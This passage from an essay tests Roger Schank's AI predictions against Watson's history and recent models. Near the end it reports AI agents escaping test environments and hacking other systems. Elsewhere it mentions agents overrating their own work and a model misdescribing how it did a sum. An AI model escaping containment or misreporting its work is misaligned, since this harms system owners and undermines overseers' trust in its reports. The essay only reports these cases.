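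IBM's replies to its critics mostly cited progress. Its executives admitted that Watson for Oncology was in its infancy, but said that it saved doctors time and would soon cover 12 cancers accounting for 80% of the world's cases. In *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype* (Darrow, 2017), a spokeswoman said that no "serious person" could easily conclude that Watson wasn't making progress on significant problems. Both claims were far more modest than "outthink cancer".

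### The business

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2014 that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hoped Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within a decade. IBM started a Watson Health unit in 2015 and bought companies to supply it with data and customers. It paid about $1 billion for Merge, which made medical imaging software, and $2.6 billion for Truven, which held a large store of health data. It also bought two smaller firms, Phytel and Explorys.

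Outsiders couldn't easily tell how this was going, because Rometty declined to report Watson's revenue separately. Darrow found that some early customers had expected a product but got a set of technologies that somebody had to combine on site, after preparing all the data. MM+M, a medical marketing magazine, reported that by 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects. By early 2021 Watson Health was taking in about $1 billion a year and reportedly losing money, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022).

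Eponymous Pickle recorded that a Wall Street Journal article about IBM's retreat prompted Schank to reissue his 2015 attack that February. The timing made the old post look like a prediction of commercial failure, but the post had made no such prediction.

On 21 January 2022, IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics products, including its imaging software, to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, which did not disclose the price (Francisco Partners, 2022). Ridley, in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, cites a Bloomberg report that it was more than $1 billion. If the price was close to that, IBM received much less than it had paid for Truven alone. The sale did not include Watson's core technology, and IBM said that it "remains committed to Watson".

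IBM still uses the name in watsonx, a platform it launched in 2023 for businesses that want to build their own AI applications. By 2024 IBM was promoting it for tasks such as customer service. Watsonx uses large language models, so it has little in common with the quiz player apart from the brand.

Schank's complaint that Watson lacked understanding explains only some of this. The purchases were expensive, the product took a lot of work to install, and customers had alternatives. Claudia Perlich, who had worked at IBM's Watson research centre, said in remarks quoted by Science-Based Medicine that data scientists could probably find free software that did whatever Watson did, or build it themselves. Those alternatives were also statistical, so if statistics had been the whole problem, they should have failed too.

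### The winter of the 1980s

Schank drew on his own experience when he predicted that "AI winter is coming soon." In the early 1980s, companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to work out the parts needed for each customer's order, and said that this program and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Governments also invested, partly out of fear of Japan, and in 1983 DARPA began a large programme whose showpiece was to be a self-driving military vehicle.

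*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes what followed. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies found that software meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few firms could afford that. Interest in AI fell for about two decades.

Schank wrote in 2015 that this winter began in 1984, which is too early, since the boom was then close to its height. In 1984 he gave one of the gloomier talks on a conference panel about the "dark ages" of AI. The transcript by McDermott and colleagues shows that his Yale colleague Drew McDermott introduced the phrase "AI Winter" there and thought the worst case unlikely. Schank said he had answered "Yes" when a former student asked him whether doomsday was coming.

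He also explained how it would happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training. When those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials, and research money would dry up. Haigh's account doesn't mention such complaints, and it attributes some of what happened to budget cuts. But corporate disappointment and DARPA's retreat were both central, so Schank deserves a good deal of credit for the warning.

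### Why it didn't happen again

Another panellist, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, disagreed with Schank in 1984. He doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI and thought they would instead become better informed about what it could do. His prediction fit the late 1980s poorly, but it describes the aftermath of Watson quite well. Hospitals dropped the product, and hundreds of other companies kept developing AI for health care.

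The difference was probably that much of the 1980s AI industry had bet on expert systems and had little else to sell when they disappointed, whereas Watson was one company's product line. Kelly claimed that Watson's quiz victory had ended the AI winter, but Haigh credits the revival of the 2010s to deep learning, which many other companies were pursuing and which IBM's troubles did not discredit.

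Schank's forecast that an AI winter would come soon **failed**. A winter could still come, but eleven years of growth rule out "soon". Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centres. That is more than a hundred times what Watson Health earned in a year.

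Schank's forecast that IBM's slogans would deter other researchers also **failed**. He had noticed a real decline in work on knowledge representation and case-based reasoning, but Haigh, in another column for Communications of the ACM, traces the field's turn towards probability and statistics to the years after the 1980s crash, long before IBM advertised a cognitive era. Some of the older work continued, including Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, and a private company still licenses it. Research on language expanded enormously after 2016, mostly using the statistical methods that Schank thought would lead nowhere.

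## How later AI systems compare with his claims

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on those statistical methods, to the general public on 30 November 2022. Schank died two months later, in January 2023, and doesn't seem to have published anything about it. But his criteria are specific enough to apply to later AI systems.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. Over an enormous amount of text, the training software repeatedly adjusts the network's huge number of internal values, called weights, to make the right word a little more likely. Developers usually train the model further on answers that people prefer and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. They don't write scripts for it about subways or earthquakes, as Schank's students did for their programs.

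### Reasoning

A mathematical proof is the best evidence on reasoning because a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's language model, Claude.

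He published it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from definitions and earlier results. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein describes his own check, in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second checker found no errors.

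It is unclear how much of the reasoning was Claude's, because Alpöge is an expert and guided it for months. The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 are better evidence of an AI system's own reasoning, since Torres says most came from a single prompt.

Schank might not have been impressed by AI systems that find new proofs. He had majored in mathematics, and in December 2016 he wrote on Education Outrage that he didn't believe maths teaches you to think, but he was complaining about schools. Finding a new proof means forming a hypothesis, seeing it fail and inventing another, which is close to how he described creative thinking, though it doesn't require knowing what a friend is worried about.

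### Predicting what will happen

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI forecasting programs ("bots") with professional human forecasters on questions about real events. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier the professionals had been well ahead:

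| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten. A second benchmark gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record.

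Schank wanted machines to predict the consequences of actions, which is a bit different from predicting the news. You can forecast a company's sales from past figures without much idea of why people buy its products. But questions about the future are hard to answer by looking up stored text, since nobody has written the answer yet.

### Feelings, beliefs and the sleeping pills

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests in which the test-taker judges what someone is feeling or how best to handle an emotional situation. People had averaged 56% in the studies that first validated the tests.

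*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on tests of understanding what others believe and mean. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched or beat people at understanding hints and recognizing false beliefs. It did badly at recognizing a faux pas, where a speaker gives offence without knowing some crucial fact. This seems to have been due to caution, because GPT-4 did well when the researchers asked it only which explanation was more likely.

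In both studies, the question specified what the model should look for. Schank's example of the friend buying sleeping pills is harder, because the listener has to notice the danger unprompted. The nearest published test is in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, by Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in which a user mentions losing a job and then asks about tall bridges in New York. Some chatbots expressed sympathy about the job and then listed bridges. Schank expected almost exactly this mistake from Watson, and these chatbots were far more capable than Watson.

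Models do better when the risk is plain. McBain, Cantor and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each (*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, 2025). None directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but the chatbots didn't reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk. Later that year, OpenAI reported that an updated model met the company's own standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, based on automated grading (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

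A model can connect pills with suicide, which Schank thought word-based systems couldn't do, but as of 2025 models didn't do so reliably enough for anyone to depend on them. These studies also looked at questions from people asking on their own behalf, not from someone worried about a friend.

### Pursuing a goal

Schank's list also included goals and plans. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, models that can use a computer and work through many steps, could complete jobs that people had done for pay. The test used 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

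An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for the version released that November, about twice that of its nearest listed rival.

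That is fast progress for 13 months, though the agent still fails on most projects. When asked to redesign a bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents tend to overrate their own work, and it got better results by adding a second agent as a critic. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, by Hong (2026), reports that none of six models did the research group Epoch AI's own work tasks to the standard it expects of an employee.

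The index also leaves out projects that require dealing with people, so it doesn't test whether an agent can find out that a client wants something different from what the brief describes. Schank would have considered this the interesting part of the work. Still, an agent that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out is planning in the ordinary sense, even if someone else chose the goal.

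### Learning from every interaction

Language models fit Schank's learning criterion least well because their weights normally stay fixed after release. A model shown the story of the Iranian earthquake in a thousand separate conversations would start each one with the same weights.

Within one conversation, a chatbot can refer back to anything said earlier, because the conversation so far is part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. Many products also save notes or past conversations and add the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to cover a user's past chats. With a memory like that, a chatbot could tell Schank that he had already shown it the earthquake story, which is the response he had wanted from his Yale program.

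Deployed systems now do some of what Schank asked for, but mostly by keeping notes, like a person with severe amnesia who keeps an excellent diary. Notes work well for facts, such as the name of your dog, but less well for skills, because reading about how to do something is a poor substitute for practice. A note about one user also doesn't help anyone else until the developer trains a new version.

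### The ten questions

No one seems to have published a test of recent models on Schank's ten questions from 2017, but what each question requires is fairly clear.

| What the question requires | Schank's questions, shortened |
|---|---|
| Common sense | What will a friend who has just ordered pizza eat? Can Watson help me make smarter decisions? Does what I am writing make sense? |
| Acquaintance with the asker | What do you think of my driving to New York? What did I advise a boy who wants to leave school and repair cars? Is there anything else I need to know? How can I grow my business? |
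| A life of one's own | What would you first ask Bob Dylan? What would you ask Stephen King about writing a novel? Do you love your parents, your spouse or your dog more? |

Schank explained in FinTech Futures that answering the pizza question requires knowing that people eat what they order, don't like to waste it and usually eat pizza with their hands. Researchers have tested this kind of knowledge extensively. In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues asked models to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation. People scored over 95%, and the best models of the time scored below 48%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 95.3% for GPT-4. The test was multiple choice, and its questions had been public for years, so some may have leaked into GPT-4's training data. Even so, a current model could very likely say what the friend will have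 for dinner.

Schank's questions about the asker are an unfair test of machines because a human stranger would struggle with them too. Schank wrote that his question about driving to New York is hard to answer if you don't know who is asking. The asker might have an old car, or might want to stay overnight in Virginia on the way. Insurance Thought Leadership's *10 Questions That Reveal AI's Limits* predicted that software would easily supply routes, travel times and weather forecasts but miss whether the driver would enjoy the trip. A chatbot can ask for the missing details, as a sensible stranger would, and one with stored memory might already have a record of the car.

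One question in Schank's test for machines was what he had advised a boy who wants to repair cars. He wrote that you could guess his advice if you knew him, and that no AI could. But he had spent years publishing his view that children should follow their own interests and that hardly anyone needs algebra, so a model trained on large amounts of published text is better placed than most people to guess what he told the boy.

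The last group of questions belongs with his fleshist claim, which is **not testable**. A language model has no parents, spouse or dog, so the correct answer to the question about love is that it doesn't apply. A model could easily write the questions Schank had for Dylan, which were whether he considers his songs literature and whether he helped a generation protest against injustice. Schank would have replied that the model wasn't curious about the answers, just as he said that a real AI novelist would be "bursting" to describe an experience. That may well be true, but nothing the model writes could settle it.

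Schank's claim about what machines can do is testable. He was right about the machines of 2015 but wrong as a forecaster. Within 11 years, well within what he meant by "any time soon", machines could prove theorems, forecast events about as well as professionals, answer questions about feelings and finish some jobs that take people days. They are still unreliable, and their ability to learn from experience is limited.

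### Did statistics get there?

Schank thought that abilities like these depended on representing knowledge by hand. His argument went wrong in treating background knowledge as something that text leaves out, because a lot of it turned out to be in other texts. In his example, "The Times They Are a-Changin'", the song never mentions Vietnam. But people have written a great deal about the song and about the 1960s, and a model that learns to predict that writing can pick up the connection.

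Schank also assumed that a statistical system would contain only counts. Researchers can now partly check this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, produced particular answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced this with the representation of California, it answered "Sacramento". So the model was combining two facts in sequence rather than just recalling a sentence that contained both Dallas and Austin.

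The researchers also found that the model planned a rhyme in advance. Given a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it activated "rabbit" as a possible last word before writing any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The method gave them useful insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this is evidence only that models sometimes plan and reason internally.

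The same study found that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. Claude added two numbers by estimating the rough size of the total and working out the last digit separately. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), probably makes the best case that models lack understanding. The researchers asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but often failed to apply the concepts. One model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. A person who could give that explanation would hardly ever make that mistake, so a correct definition is weaker evidence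 of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a student. The models in the study are now old, but the same caution still applies to any test designed for people.

That supports Schank's view that machines can sound more intelligent than they are. His claim about method still failed, because the models did gain the abilities. There are two better defenses of that claim. The first is that recent models learn from more than text, since their developers also train them by rewarding correct solutions. The second is that the Riemann proof relied on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people had translated into Lean's formal language. Mathlib is knowledge representation of a kind Schank would have recognized, but it contains theorems, and nobody had to build a similar library of facts about pizza, jealousy or lost jobs.

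### Household robots

Schank's claims about robots have held up better. In his Edge answer, he wrote that a useful robot servant would have to understand complaints such as "Robot, you overcooked that again". Language models can handle such complaints, but progress on robots that do housework has been much slower.

In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published *π0.5*, which describes robots that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never seen. The robots put dishes in sinks and made beds without a human controlling them, but they made mistakes and handled only a limited range of chores. That October, another company, 1X, began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid household robot. Joanna Stern tried it for the Wall Street Journal and found that an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling it during her visit. It took about five minutes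 to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to let its staff guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

Software for controlling robots has improved since then. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version. However, the company ran the test itself, and a simulation doesn't show how well a robot would work in a real kitchen. Schank's 2015 statement that nobody was close to building a useful robot servant held for at least ten years. His 2014 "never" looks much more doubtful, because he was talking about a robot capable of deep conversation, and conversation is the part that has advanced most.

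### Fear, regulation and rights

Schank thought there was nothing to fear from a machine that "has no idea what it is doing". That doesn't follow, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing. Anthropic restricts Fable 5.2 because people could misuse its abilities to build bioweapons or launch widespread cyberattacks. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

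Governments no longer treat AI regulation as silly. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). A law can be foolish, so these powers are weaker evidence against Schank than the incidents are. He was mainly mocking the idea that robots would take over the world, and they have not, but he also wrote that "there is nothing we can produce that anyone should be frightened of". His claim about fear and regulation **failed**.

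On rights, Schank argued that servants have human needs and computers don't. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, though it says it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Business Standard's report on the ban, *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026), also includes the view of Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. The ban is a rule for customers, and neither Anthropic nor Suleyman is discussing civil rights such as voting or owning property. Schank's claim about rights is **not testable** for now, because there is no agreed way to find out whether a machine has needs of its own.

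Suleyman's other objection would have appealed to Schank less. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026), he calls protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous" because models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control. He agrees with Schank that machines have no feelings to protect, but thinks people have good reason to fear them.
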